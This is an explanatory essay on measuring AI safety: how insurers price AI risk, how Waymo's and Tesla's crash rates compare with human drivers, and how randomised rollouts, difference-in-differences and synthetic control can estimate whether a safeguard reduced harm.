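- *Severity* is the cost of an incident. Insurers can estimate it from AI incidents and from similar losses that don't involve AI, since a chatbot that reproduces a copyrighted text creates much the same legal risk as an employee who does. Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to break the system, helps show how bad the worst cases could be.
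- *Probability* is the chance of an incident per use. Performance evaluations, which run the system on realistic tasks, supply a failure rate until claims data mature.
- *Exposure* is the amount of AI use, ideally from records of calls to the model. Revenue and headcount are cruder substitutes.

The other terms adjust for the system's design and safeguards, the sector it is used in, and the chance that one fault will hit many policyholders at once. Trout and colleagues want the discounts for safeguards to be large enough to matter. They cite nuclear insurers, whose premiums have varied by up to about 40% depending on engineering reports, and cyber insurers, who offer up to 25% off for excellent security.

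Suppose a customer-service agent handles 2 million conversations a year, and tests find a serious error in 1 of every 20,000. The insurer assumes that each error leads to a $500 claim, so it expects 100 claims and $50,000 in losses. It multiplies the expected losses by 0.9 for good safeguards, 1.2 for working in finance and 1.1 for accumulation, which gives $59,400. With a 10% profit margin, the premium is $66,000.

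Tests have an advantage over a claims history because they measure the current version of the particular system being insured. But the insurer must also assume how many errors will lead to claims, and many customers never notice the error or are satisfied with an apology. If tests predict 100 errors and the insurer assumes each will lead to a claim, but only one in ten does, the company will have 10 claims and appear to beat its expected losses by 90%, even though its agent failed as often as the tests predicted. The insurer can correct this assumption only after it has seen a fair number of claims, so tests can supplement a claims history but can't fully replace it.

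Measuring rare failures also takes a lot of testing. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 20,000 takes about 60,000 test conversations with no errors. Estimating a rate of 1 in 20,000 to the 1,082-claim standard would take about 22 million conversations. This much testing may be feasible for short chats but is much harder for an agent whose tasks last hours.

### Cover that pays above an agreed error rate

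Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Its *Insuring Generative AI* gives the example of a vendor that guarantees its software will catch at least 99% of fraudulent transactions. If the software falls short, Munich Re covers the customers' losses. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a carmaker that uses AI for final quality checks and insures itself against the error rate rising above a threshold. Prosiegel, an underwriter at the firm, summarises the idea in the slide presentation *Insuring AI* as insuring "the risk of errors above expectation".

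In this case, Munich Re and its client set the expected error rate as a threshold in their contract. They also agree on how to measure performance and what counts as an error. The data come mostly from the client's system. Munich Re reviews how the client built and monitors the model, then uses past performance, stress tests and variation over time to estimate how likely the model is to miss the threshold. The premium depends on the model's quality and stability.

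For generative AI, Munich Re proposes developing the tests together with the model's provider. Each evaluation should cover one specified task, with test data that represent the full range of inputs. If the data are too sensitive to share, continuous testing with human feedback can take their place.

Both parties have some financial reason to choose a sensible threshold. A very strict one costs Munich Re more in payouts, and a very loose one makes the vendor's guarantee less attractive to customers. This is better than a target that a company sets for itself with no money at stake. But the parties are choosing how much financial risk they are willing to trade, which may not be a level the public would consider safe.

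The absence of payouts is also weak evidence of safety. A fraud detector guaranteed to catch 99% of fraud can go from missing 2 frauds in every 1,000 one year to missing 8 the next without triggering a payout, because the guarantee allows 10.

The threshold can also change. Many applications run on another company's general-purpose model, and an update to that model can make them worse. Munich Re can then pause the cover, change the fee or adjust the threshold to keep its own risk constant. If it loosens the threshold enough, a worse system will produce no more payouts than before. Anyone using payouts to measure safety would need to know the threshold in each period and when the cover was paused.

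### What insurers now cover and exclude

Munich Re described AI exclusions as rare in its GPT-4-era paper on generative AI, but they have since spread quickly. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, filed optional wording that has let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies since January 2026. Trout and colleagues report that WR Berkley, Cincinnati Financial, Philadelphia Insurance and other large insurers have filed their own exclusions, and that US regulators have approved over 80% of such forms.

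Even so, they estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026 came from "silent coverage", meaning cyber, professional liability and other policies that cover AI losses without mentioning AI. Explicit AI cover comes either as an addition to an existing policy, often with a low limit, or as a standalone policy for problems such as false outputs, data leaks and copyright infringement. As of mid-2026, standalone limits reached $50 million, but the largest companies are likely to want ten to a hundred times as much.

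Silent coverage and exclusions make claims a poor guide to harm. Under silent coverage, insurers may pay for an AI failure without recording that AI was involved, so they can't calculate expected AI losses. When an exclusion takes effect, claims fall because the policy no longer pays. If a company has 20 AI claims a year and a new exclusion removes 8, its claims fall to 12. This is the same 40% fall as in the earlier example, but all 20 harms still happen. For a fair comparison, the insurer would recalculate the expected number under the new wording, which would also be 12.

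### Whether insurance reduces harm

Insurers can measure risk well without reducing it. Insurance can also increase harm, because people may take less care when someone else will pay (moral hazard). In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks whether insurance reduces harm despite moral hazard, typically compared with legal liability alone. The relevant counterfactual is how the same companies would behave without insurance. Trout and colleagues offer evidence from cyber insurance and anaesthesia, but neither case makes that comparison cleanly.

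Cyber insurers differ widely in their loss ratios, meaning claims (here including some legal defence costs) divided by premiums. Trout and colleagues sort the 20 largest cyber insurance groups in US regulatory data into quarters by loss ratio. The quarter of insurers with the lowest ratios does much better than the market every year. The gap between the best and worst quarters grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware attacks surged. Trout and colleagues conclude from these differences that careful selection of clients, mandatory security controls and advice to policyholders are having an effect.

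But sorting insurers by their results guarantees a gap between the best and the worst. If all 20 were equally skilled and luck alone gave their loss ratios a standard deviation of 22 points, the best five would still beat the worst five by about 53 points on average. More volatile losses in 2020 would widen the gap without any difference in skill. A more informative test would rank insurers on one year's results and check whether the best ones also do better the next year, much as NCCI tests its modifications on later losses.

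Loss ratios also fall when premiums rise. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that insurers doubled or tripled many cyber premiums after the ransomware surge. If claims grow from $60 million to $90 million while premiums double from $100 million to $200 million, the loss ratio drops from 60% to 45%, even though losses have risen by half.

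In a survey of German businesses that Trout and colleagues also cite, cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured businesses and by 250% across the economy. If both started at 100, insured losses would end at 170 and economy-wide losses at 350, about twice as high. Insurance may not explain all of this gap, because the comparison doesn't control for who buys cover. Careful businesses may be more likely to buy it, and insurers turn away some careless ones, whose losses remain in the economy-wide figure. These differences could produce a gap even if insurance never prevented an attack. The survey is consistent with the view that insurance helps, but it can't show how much.

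The record in anaesthesia is the most persuasive of the three. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists began studying confidential claims to learn what had gone wrong. They used the findings to write safety practices, and doctors who adopted them got premium reductions of 15% to 25%. Deaths from anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 by the 1990s. Because this rate counts deaths rather than claims, changes in policy wording or in patients' willingness to sue can't explain the fall.

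The mortality record is still a before-and-after comparison. Monitoring equipment, drugs and training improved over the same decades, and some of those improvements would have spread without insurers. Trout and colleagues also report that death and permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32% of claims. That figure is weaker evidence, because the share would fall just as far if the number of severe claims stayed the same and milder claims raised the total by 75%. The mortality record supports the idea that insurance can help by pooling claims to learn what causes harm. It is weaker evidence that risk-based premiums would make AI companies more careful.

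Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to develop more like cyber insurance. They accept that insurers may be able to model driverless car crashes, which are visible and fairly frequent, but they doubt insurers will have enough chatbot and agent incidents to learn from. Companies have historically not had to report most cyber incidents, and attackers kept changing their methods, so past claims did not prepare insurers for the ransomware surge.

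Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that every new risk starts without loss data, and that testing an AI system is much cheaper than testing a nuclear plant. Nuclear insurers still estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be the right order of magnitude. A government report at the time estimated one per 20,000. This shows that insurers can sometimes estimate an incident rate well with little data. But reactors change slowly, and Trout agrees that the speed of change in AI is a serious difficulty.

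The disagreement over how insurers assess their clients matters more for incident rates. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, cyber insurers rely on long questionnaires that miss how a company has configured its safeguards. Insurers are reluctant to make more intrusive checks because clients can switch to a competitor. Most premiums therefore depend on revenue and industry, so a company that invests in security often gets no discount. Trout answers that insurers have begun to scan clients' systems continuously and agreed on some basic requirements, such as multi-factor authentication.

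He also argues that crude premiums can still help. If premiums rise with a company's size and the scale of its AI deployment, riskier growth becomes more expensive even when the insurer can't tell careful companies from careless ones. This is a good argument about total harm, but it gives little reason to expect a lower incident rate, because a company that pays by volume of use has a reason to use AI less but no extra reason to make each use safer.

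Finally, Schwarcz and Wolff worry that insurers will protect clients from lawsuits instead of protecting the public. Lawyers appointed by cyber insurers sometimes keep investigators' findings out of written records, which leaves insurers unsure which safeguards were in place when an attack succeeded. Trout concedes this and sees policy intervention as the only real remedy. Both sides therefore support disclosure laws such as California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires large AI companies to report on their safeguards. Cyber insurers were slow to pool their data on their own, and the major ones formed a partnership to do so only in 2021.

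## Measuring AI against people doing the same work

Insurers judge an AI company against its peers, so an agent with half its rivals' losses looks good even if an ordinary employee would have caused none. An AI system can also look bad despite reducing harm, if it injures hundreds of people but the people it replaced would have injured thousands. On this view, the right baseline is the harm that would have occurred if people had done the task.

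Driverless cars are the best-developed case. People and machines use the same roads and have the same kinds of accident, and public agencies record how many miles people drive and how often they crash. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes the miles its cars drive and compares their crashes with those of local drivers.

### Building a human crash benchmark

Waymo explains its five-step method on its Safety Impact hub, a web page it updates as new crash reports come in.

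1. *Choose outcomes that appear in both sets of records.* Federal rules have made driverless operators report almost any contact, and in 41% of Waymo's reported collisions no vehicle's speed changed by even 1 mph. People rarely call the police over such a bump. Waymo therefore compares crashes that injure someone, set off an airbag, or cause a serious injury or death.
2. *Match the roads and vehicles.* The human figures come from police crash records and traffic estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways.
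3. *Count crashed vehicles, not crashes.* The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so the United States had 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022. A company counts each of its own cars that crashes. Against the lower figure, a fleet that drove exactly like people would look almost twice as dangerous.
4. *Weight the human rate by location.* Suppose people have 4 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 1 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 1.6. A fleet that does 80% of its driving downtown should face a benchmark of 3.4.
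5. *Add the crashes that people never report.* The US road safety regulator estimates that police don't hear about 32% of injury crashes. Dividing the recorded rate by 0.68 corrects for this.

Waymo applies the last correction only to the broad injury category. Nobody has estimated how many airbag crashes go unreported, so the human airbag rate is probably a little too low, which makes Waymo look worse by comparison. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for time of day, because the traffic data are annual averages.

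### Waymo's results

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Multiplying those miles by human drivers' crash rates gives the number of crashes expected if people had driven the same distance.

| Crashes involving | Expected from people | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
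| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals are calculated from the crash counts, assuming that crashes happen independently and that the human rate is exactly right. They account for chance variation in the counts but not for a poorly chosen benchmark. Waymo does not yet report deaths separately because its cars haven't driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison.

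The reduction varies a lot by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles where the benchmark predicts 404, which is 96% fewer. It had 93% fewer pedestrian injury crashes. Front-to-rear injury crashes were only 48% lower, at 88 against a predicted 169. A driverless car can avoid running a red light, but it has less control over whether the driver behind hits it. Front-to-rear crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

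Earlier peer-reviewed studies by Waymo's researchers found similar results. The first covered 7.1 million miles and estimated an 80% reduction in injury crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to 56.7 million miles and eleven crash types, and again found the largest reduction at intersections. The overall reduction has barely changed while the mileage has grown 38-fold, so chance in the early data can't explain it.

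*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage, so it can cover every company that reports driverless crashes. The pattern agrees with the large reductions that Waymo found in intersection and single-vehicle crashes. However, this method can't detect a change in the overall crash rate, because a fleet that had twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

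### How far the result moves with the benchmark

The main independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) account for unreported crashes by removing minor crashes from the driverless side rather than adding missing ones to the human side. They read descriptions of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on its doors. Of the 736 that were real crashes on public roads with the automation in control, only 22% were rated "maybe" or higher.

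Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Its rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers, with an interval of 60% to 75%. The rate of crashes with a known injury was 81% lower. Judging what a reasonable person would report is subjective, but the result supports Waymo's central claim.

The results vary by city. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, though Waymo had driven few miles there. Waymo's own hub reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes for San Francisco.

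Part of this gap comes from comparing all crashes with injury crashes, but the human benchmarks differ too. Without Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, its injury rate for human drivers in Phoenix is 1.33 per million miles, the same as the institute's. In Los Angeles, Waymo's rate is 1.69 and the institute's is 1.73. In San Francisco, Waymo's rate is 4.56, which is 3.6 times the institute's 1.27. The most likely reason is that Teoh and colleagues use the average for the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

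San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of its expected injury crashes, so this choice affects the total. The next table keeps Waymo's 183 injury crashes fixed and changes only the benchmark.

| Human benchmark | Expected injury crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's own | 1,024 | 82% |
| No correction for unreported crashes | 696 | 74% |
| Institute's San Francisco rate, with the correction | 625 | 71% |
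| Institute's San Francisco rate, no correction | 425 | 57% |

The bottom row is too harsh on Waymo, which has to report even minor alleged injuries, a requirement human drivers don't face. Waymo is also right in principle to weight by location, because dense districts are more dangerous. Even this benchmark leaves a reduction of more than half, so the finding that Waymo crashes less than local drivers looks solid, though the exact figure of 82% is much less certain.

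Waymo's injury rate may be lower partly because its cars often have nobody inside to be hurt. Of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved an empty Waymo. Someone was hurt, or may have been, in 6 of those 31 crashes and in 15 of the 33 with passengers. If crashes with empty cars had hurt people as often as the others, the reduction in crashes with a known or possible injury would be about 66% instead of 75%. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its airbag crashes have fallen just as much as its injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty seats don't explain most of the result.

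A stricter benchmark would use only sober, attentive drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so beating it doesn't make a car "safe". If careful drivers had half the average injury rate, Waymo's 82% reduction would shrink to 64%. Nobody can calculate the real figure, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. The average is the right benchmark for estimating the effect of replacing today's drivers, some of whom drive drunk, but the stricter one is better for deciding how safe a machine ought to be.

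Insurance claims allow a comparison with people driving newer cars. Waymo reports that in a 25-million-mile study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, its cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Compared with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so vehicle age explains very little of Waymo's advantage. Claims are a useful second source because they don't depend on anyone calling the police, though this study was not independent of Waymo.

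None of this necessarily applies to other driverless cars. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared the crash rates of Waymo and Cruise cars with that of human Uber drivers in San Francisco. Waymo's rate was lower than the Uber drivers', and Cruise's was much higher. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

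### Tesla's comparisons

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver watches the road and remains responsible. According to Electrek, Tesla reports one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD and one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) relays Tesla's figures for its own cars driven manually.

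| Comparison group | Miles per major collision | Apparent reduction with FSD |
|---|---|---|
| Average US driver | 660,000 | 88% |
| Manual Teslas without active safety features | 855,000 | 84% |
| Manual Teslas with active safety features | 2.2 million | 58% |

Active safety features include automatic emergency braking and lane-departure correction. New Teslas have them whether or not the owner uses FSD, so only the bottom row comes close to isolating the effect of FSD. When Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, made the same adjustment to Tesla's earlier highway figures, the advantage shrank from 5.9 times to 1.8 times. He notes that the average US car is more than 12 years old and often lacks safety equipment that is now standard.

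The top row also mixes two definitions of a crash. Tesla calculates the US average from a federal sample of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow, but it counts its own crashes mostly by whether airbags or similar restraints deployed. A car can need a tow without its airbags going off, so some crashes count against the average driver but would not count against FSD. Koopman adds that a very violent crash can destroy the equipment that reports it. That would distort the comparison with the US average more than the comparison between Teslas, which all report in the same way.

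Tesla's case is stronger than it looks from the headline ratio. The company says the most direct comparison is within its own fleet, because the cars are the same brand and have the same sensors. It accepts that the assumptions behind its US average could make the figure too high or too low. It also notes that people fail to report many crashes, which makes human drivers look safer than they are.

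Tesla has also partly answered the criticism about road type. FSD drives 63% of its miles on highways, compared with 46% for manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Major collisions are about three times as frequent per mile on other roads, so this difference would make FSD's overall rate about 16% lower even if FSD had no effect. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier supporting its application for European approval, removes most of this problem by comparing rates on the same type of road. FSD's rate of major collisions is 69% lower than that of manually driven Teslas with active safety features on main arterial roads, 50% lower on urban collector roads and 40% lower on local streets.

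Drivers still choose when to switch FSD on. According to the dossier, its analysis can't control for weather, congestion, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and its results are associations, not causal estimates. If drivers take over in heavy rain, those dangerous miles count as manual driving, which lowers FSD's crash rate and raises the baseline.

Tesla attributes a crash to Full Self-Driving (FSD) if the system was active within the previous five seconds. Tesla says this allows time for the driver to notice a hazard and take control. Federal reporting rules use 30 seconds. If FSD creates a dangerous situation, the driver takes over and the car crashes eight seconds later, Tesla counts it as a manual driving crash.

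Supervision also changes what the result means. Waymo's figures compare a machine with a person, whereas Tesla's compare a person assisted by a machine with a person driving alone. A driver who takes over in time to prevent a crash improves FSD's record. Tesla's figures may show that the combination is safer, but they can't show how safe the software would be by itself.

Tesla's early robotaxi service in Austin bears more directly on that question. Electrek reports 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles, and calls this about four times the human rate. But that counts every crash Tesla had to report to the federal regulator. If only 22% were serious enough to involve the police, as Teoh and colleagues found for earlier driverless crashes, the rate would be about 3.8 per million miles, close to the 3.5 they give for human drivers in Austin. The true share may be higher, because regulators stopped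 requiring reports of the most trivial incidents in June 2025, and 14 crashes are too few for a firm comparison.

Past revisions are another reason for caution. *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2023) examines changes Tesla made in January 2023 to its reports on Autopilot, an older driver-assistance system. Tesla had published separate crash rates for manual driving with and without active safety features, then merged them. For the first quarter of 2021, the original rates were 48.8 crashes per 100 million miles with the features and 102.2 without them, and the merged rate was 101.6. A merged rate so close to the second implies that almost all manual driving took place without the features. Yet emergency braking turns on automatically whenever a Tesla starts, and a survey of cars from several makers found 93% of front crash prevention systems switched on.

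Autopilot's crash rate that quarter was 51% lower than the original rate for cars with active safety features. Its revised rate was 79% lower than the merged baseline. Goodall considers several explanations, including missing data and an unusual way of classifying crashes, but can't determine which is right. Tesla's newer reports again separate cars with active safety features from those without. Cars without them accounted for less than 1% of manual miles in North America in 2025, which makes the merged baseline look even stranger, although they were probably a larger share of the fleet in 2021.

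Insurers' data offer an outside check, and so far they have been less favourable to Tesla than to Waymo. In Claims Journal's *Tesla, Rivals Get Low Marks for Automated-Driving Technology* (2024), the president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety says that claims data show no reduction from partial automation such as Autopilot and FSD. By contrast, he says, automatic emergency braking cuts rear-end collisions by about half. CollisionWeek's *HLDI Reports Tesla Model S with Advanced Features Have Fewer Physical Damage* (2018) is slightly more positive. It reports that Autopilot lowered collision claims, but attributes the fall in injury claims to the car's wider set of crash avoidance features. Both findings predate the current FSD software. Notebookcheck's *Tesla insurance gets 50% cheaper when FSD is driving* describes a newer discount, but a price reflects what an insurer expects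 and whom it wants to attract, not the claims it has paid.

### Medicine, code and conversation

Clinical AI is probably the easiest of these three to compare with people. A hospital can have doctors and an AI system assess the same patients separately, so that neither gets easier cases, and then check both against later test results. But hospitals mostly use AI to advise doctors, which resembles Tesla's arrangement more than Waymo's. A doctor may catch the system's mistakes or defer to them, so the AI's error rate alone doesn't determine the pair's error rate.

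Unequal reporting distorts these comparisons too. If a hospital reviews every AI-assisted diagnosis but only one in five of the others, and both groups contain the same share of errors, AI will appear to cause five times as many errors per diagnosis. Comparing every scrape on a driverless car with only the human crashes reported to police creates the same bias.

A company can compare the share of coding agents' changes that cause a fault for customers with the share of developers' changes that do. The main difficulty is that developers decide which tasks to give the agents. Suppose routine changes cause faults 1% of the time and hard ones 10%, whoever writes them. If 90% of the agents' changes and 50% of the developers' are routine, the agents' fault rate is 1.9% and the developers' is 5.5%. The agents appear 65% safer even though they are equally skilled. Assigning tasks at random would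 remove this bias, and is far easier with software changes than with car journeys.

Chatbots are harder to compare with people because often no particular person would have done the same work. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain might otherwise have called a nurse, searched the web or done nothing. Suppose that 50 of every 10,000 such people come to harm after using the chatbot, and that 20 would after calling a nurse, 100 after searching the web and 150 after doing nothing. Compared with calling a nurse, using the chatbot raises harm by 150%. But if 20% would have called a nurse, 50% would have searched the web and 30% would have done nothing, 99 of every 10,000 would be expected to come to harm without the chatbot, so the chatbot cuts harm by about half.

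The same choice arises for the conversations about self-harm discussed earlier. A trained crisis counsellor is a reasonable standard for how a chatbot should respond, but is the right counterfactual only for users who would otherwise have reached one.

### When AI adds work that nobody would have done

A lower harm rate than people's reduces total harm only if AI replaces enough human work:

**net change in harm = AI tasks × AI harm rate − displaced human tasks × human harm rate**

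Dividing the AI harm rate by the human one gives the share of AI tasks that must replace human tasks for total harm to stay level. Waymo has 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, so 100 Waymo miles cause about as many injury crashes as 18 human miles. Waymo therefore reduces injury crashes as long as more than 18 of every 100 miles it drives replace human driving.

Crashes would rise only if more than 80% of Waymo's own miles were new, rather than replacing human driving. On its hub, Waymo mistakenly applies the 80% to growth in overall traffic. If Waymo replaced every human driver in a city, total mileage would have to rise more than fivefold before injury crashes exceeded their old level.

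New miles can still reduce the benefit. Suppose 40 of every 100 Waymo miles are empty trips between passengers, and that all the passengers would otherwise have driven themselves. The 100 Waymo miles then replace only 60 human-driven miles, and the net reduction is 70% instead of 82%. If a third of those passengers would have taken a train or stayed at home, the Waymo miles replace only 40 human-driven miles and the reduction is 55%. The benefit would shrink less in a comparison with human-driven taxis, which also travel empty between customers. Teoh and colleagues warn that extra robotaxi traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit of having fewer people in the cars.

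The number of software changes can grow much faster than traffic. For example, a company's developers make 1,000 changes a year, 20 of which cause faults. The company switches to agents with half the fault rate and, because changes now cost less, makes 3,000 a year. The agents cause 30 faults, so customers experience 50% more faults than before. Faults rose because only a third of the agents' changes replaced human work, below the break-even share of a half.

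Some AI activity replaces almost no human work. Few scammers could phone thousands of parents in their children's voices without AI, so comparing the harm per call with that of a human impersonator would miss nearly all of the added harm. Such new activity can also prevent harm. An agent might search old code for security flaws that no engineer would have had time to look for. The human baseline for that work includes the break-ins that the undiscovered flaws would have allowed.

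The displaced share therefore matters as much as the harm rate and is harder to measure. A company could ask a random sample of users what they would have done without the system, but people are poor at predicting this. It could also check whether human work fell as AI use grew. If a city's robotaxi trips rise by a million and its human taxi trips fall by 300,000, the other 700,000 replaced private car trips, bus rides, walks or no trip at all, and each of those has a different expected harm.

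## Measuring against a group that did not get the safeguard

A human baseline can show whether an AI system causes less harm than people, but not whether a particular safeguard made it safer. If Waymo released a software update that did nothing, its cars would still have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Judging the update means estimating how many crashes the same cars would have had without it.

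Companies often use the incident rate from just before a change as the baseline for measuring its effect. Suppose a company adds a filter for dangerous medical advice to its chatbot, and harmful replies fall from 10 to 6 per million conversations. The company reports a 40% reduction. Over the same months, the rate also falls from 10 to 8 among similar users who did not get the filter, because a new model gives everyone better answers. The filter therefore reduced harmful replies from an expected 8 per million to 6, a 25% reduction.

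Researchers in causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from coincidences, give before-and-after comparisons little weight. According to *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025), the main danger is that the two periods differ in some way unrelated to the algorithm under study. In a paper on road safety, Elvik (2002) writes that simple before-and-after studies "should never be trusted".

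Dividing incidents by use doesn't fully solve the problem, because harm may not grow in proportion to use. *Reliability of Safety Management Methods* (Srinivasan, Gross and Bahar, 2016), a guide for US highway agencies, gives the example of a road where traffic doubles from 5,000 to 10,000 vehicles a day and crashes rise only from 9 to 12. Crashes per vehicle fall by a third, although nobody has made the road safer. If AI incidents behave similarly, part of the fall in incidents per use since 2023 would have happened without any improvement in AI.

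An analyst with no comparison group can at least extend the earlier trend, a method called interrupted time series. If the chatbot's rate was 14, 12 and 10 in the three quarters before the filter, extending the trend gives 8 for the next quarter, so the estimated reduction is again 25%. This assumes the trend would have continued, but a new model can suddenly change AI harm rates. A comparison group that gets the same new model at the same time avoids this problem.

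### Randomised and staged rollouts

The most reliable way to get a comparison group is to give the safeguard to a random half of accounts. The two halves should then be alike on average, even in unmeasured ways, such as how many users are in distress. Tesla's comparison lacks this protection because drivers choose when to switch on Full Self-Driving.

The company also has to detect harm equally well in both halves. If the safeguard logs dangerous conversations, the company will detect a larger share of the harm in the half that has it, so recorded harm could rise there even if the safeguard cut actual harm by 50%.

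In a staged rollout, everyone eventually gets the safeguard, and the people still waiting serve as the comparison group. This works if a user's place in the queue is unrelated to their risk. If a company starts with its paying customers, and they have 4 harms per million conversations while everyone else has 12, a useless safeguard will appear to cut harm by two-thirds during the first stage. Putting accounts in random order fixes this. However, stages that last only a few days are too short to reveal harms that build up over months, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

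### Interference and changing models

Both designs assume that one user's safeguard doesn't affect what happens to other users. Statisticians call a breach of this assumption interference, and it is likely with deliberate misuse. Suppose a company tests a scam filter on a random half of its accounts, and each half would otherwise produce 1,000 scams. The filter blocks 500 scams, but the scammers behind 250 of those switch to accounts without the filter and carry them out there. The company sees 500 scams in one half and 1,250 in the other, an apparent reduction of 60%. But the total has fallen by only 12.5%, from 2,000 to 1,750. Extending the filter to every account would stop this switching, but some scammers might move to another company's chatbot.

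Interference can also hide a benefit. If people who see a warning about false medical advice tell friends in the comparison group, that group becomes more careful too.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which mainly concerns trials of how AI changes people's performance, recommends randomising at the level where interference occurs. For a safeguard in schools, this could mean randomising whole schools instead of individual pupils. This reduces the effective sample size, because 10,000 pupils in 20 schools provide only 20 independent units. The guidelines also warn that people in the control group may use AI tools they aren't supposed to have.

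Another threat is that the model changes during the study. Willison (2025) notes that the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT had received five major updates by May 2025, about a year after its launch. A long trial could easily end up testing a safeguard on a model that has since been replaced. The guidelines recommend pinning the model version, which keeps updates from affecting the results but may leave users with an older and less safe model. If the company updates the model for both groups at the same time, the comparison stays fair, though the result is an average over several models. If it updates the model only for the group with the safeguard, researchers can't separate the safeguard's effect from the update's.

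*Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) offers a way to estimate the effect of a new model that has had no trial, though only as a range. One version of the method uses outcomes from before any AI was in use. It assumes that a correct alert leaves people no worse off than before, a wrong alert leaves them no better off, and the absence of an alert changes little. Old data give a less precise estimate the more a new model intervenes. The range for a model that raised many alerts was more than three times as wide as for one that raised few.

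### Difference-in-differences and synthetic control

If nobody has randomised, an analyst can look for people who missed the safeguard for some other reason, such as living in a country where it launched later. Difference-in-differences subtracts their change from the change in the group with the safeguard. For the medical filter:

**effect = (6 − 10) − (8 − 10) = −2 per million**

The key assumption is parallel trends, meaning that the gap between the groups would have stayed the same without the safeguard. The groups don't need to start at the same rate, but the answer is less certain if they don't. Suppose the comparison group had fallen from 5 to 4. If the filter group would have fallen by the same amount without the filter, its expected rate is 9 and the reduction is 33%. If it would have fallen by the same proportion, its expected rate is 8 and the reduction is 25%. Srinivasan and colleagues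 use proportions, which seems sensible for rates that can't go below zero, but the four rates alone don't show which assumption is right.

Analysts usually check whether the two groups' incident rates followed similar trends over several periods before the safeguard, but many AI products don't have a long enough history for this. Companies that adopt a safeguard also tend to make other changes. A chatbot company that adds age checks after a lawsuit may retrain its model in the same month. An analyst who compared it with a rival that did neither would attribute the combined effect of both changes to the age checks.

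Synthetic control combines several groups into a comparison when no single one is similar enough. Suppose a safeguard launches in one country, where the harm rate is 10. Two countries without it have rates of 14 and 8. Weighting the country at 14 by one-third and the country at 8 by two-thirds produces a synthetic country with a rate of 10. If the rates in those two countries then fall to 11 and 6.5, the synthetic rate falls to 8, which is the rate that would be expected in the launch country without the safeguard.

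The analyst weights untreated countries so that their combined incident rate matches the treated country's rate over many earlier periods, then assumes that the two would have kept matching without the safeguard. Researchers have used this method to check forest carbon credits. It is harder to apply to AI because companies often release a safeguard worldwide within days, leaving no untreated countries to combine. When incidents are rare, the weights may also fit random noise.

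### Regression to the mean

A comparison group can still mislead if the company added the safeguard because its record had just been unusually bad. Cases picked for an unusually bad result tend to look better when measured again, even if nothing has changed. This tendency, called regression to the mean, arises because a bad result usually reflects both high risk and bad luck, and the bad luck is unlikely to repeat.

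Road engineers know the problem well because they usually treat "black spots", places with many recent accidents. The Transportation Research Board's *Illustration of Regression to the Mean* describes an intersection where crashes rose in 1992, which could have led engineers to treat it in 1993. Crashes would probably have fallen even if they had done nothing.

Srinivasan and colleagues demonstrate this with ten years of simulated crashes at untreated sites. They pick the best and worst sites, then compare the first five years with the last five.

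| Simulated sites | Crashes before | Crashes after | Simple change | Empirical Bayes estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 with many crashes | 338 | 237 | −30% | −1% |
| 100 with many crashes | 618 | 499 | −19% | +6% |
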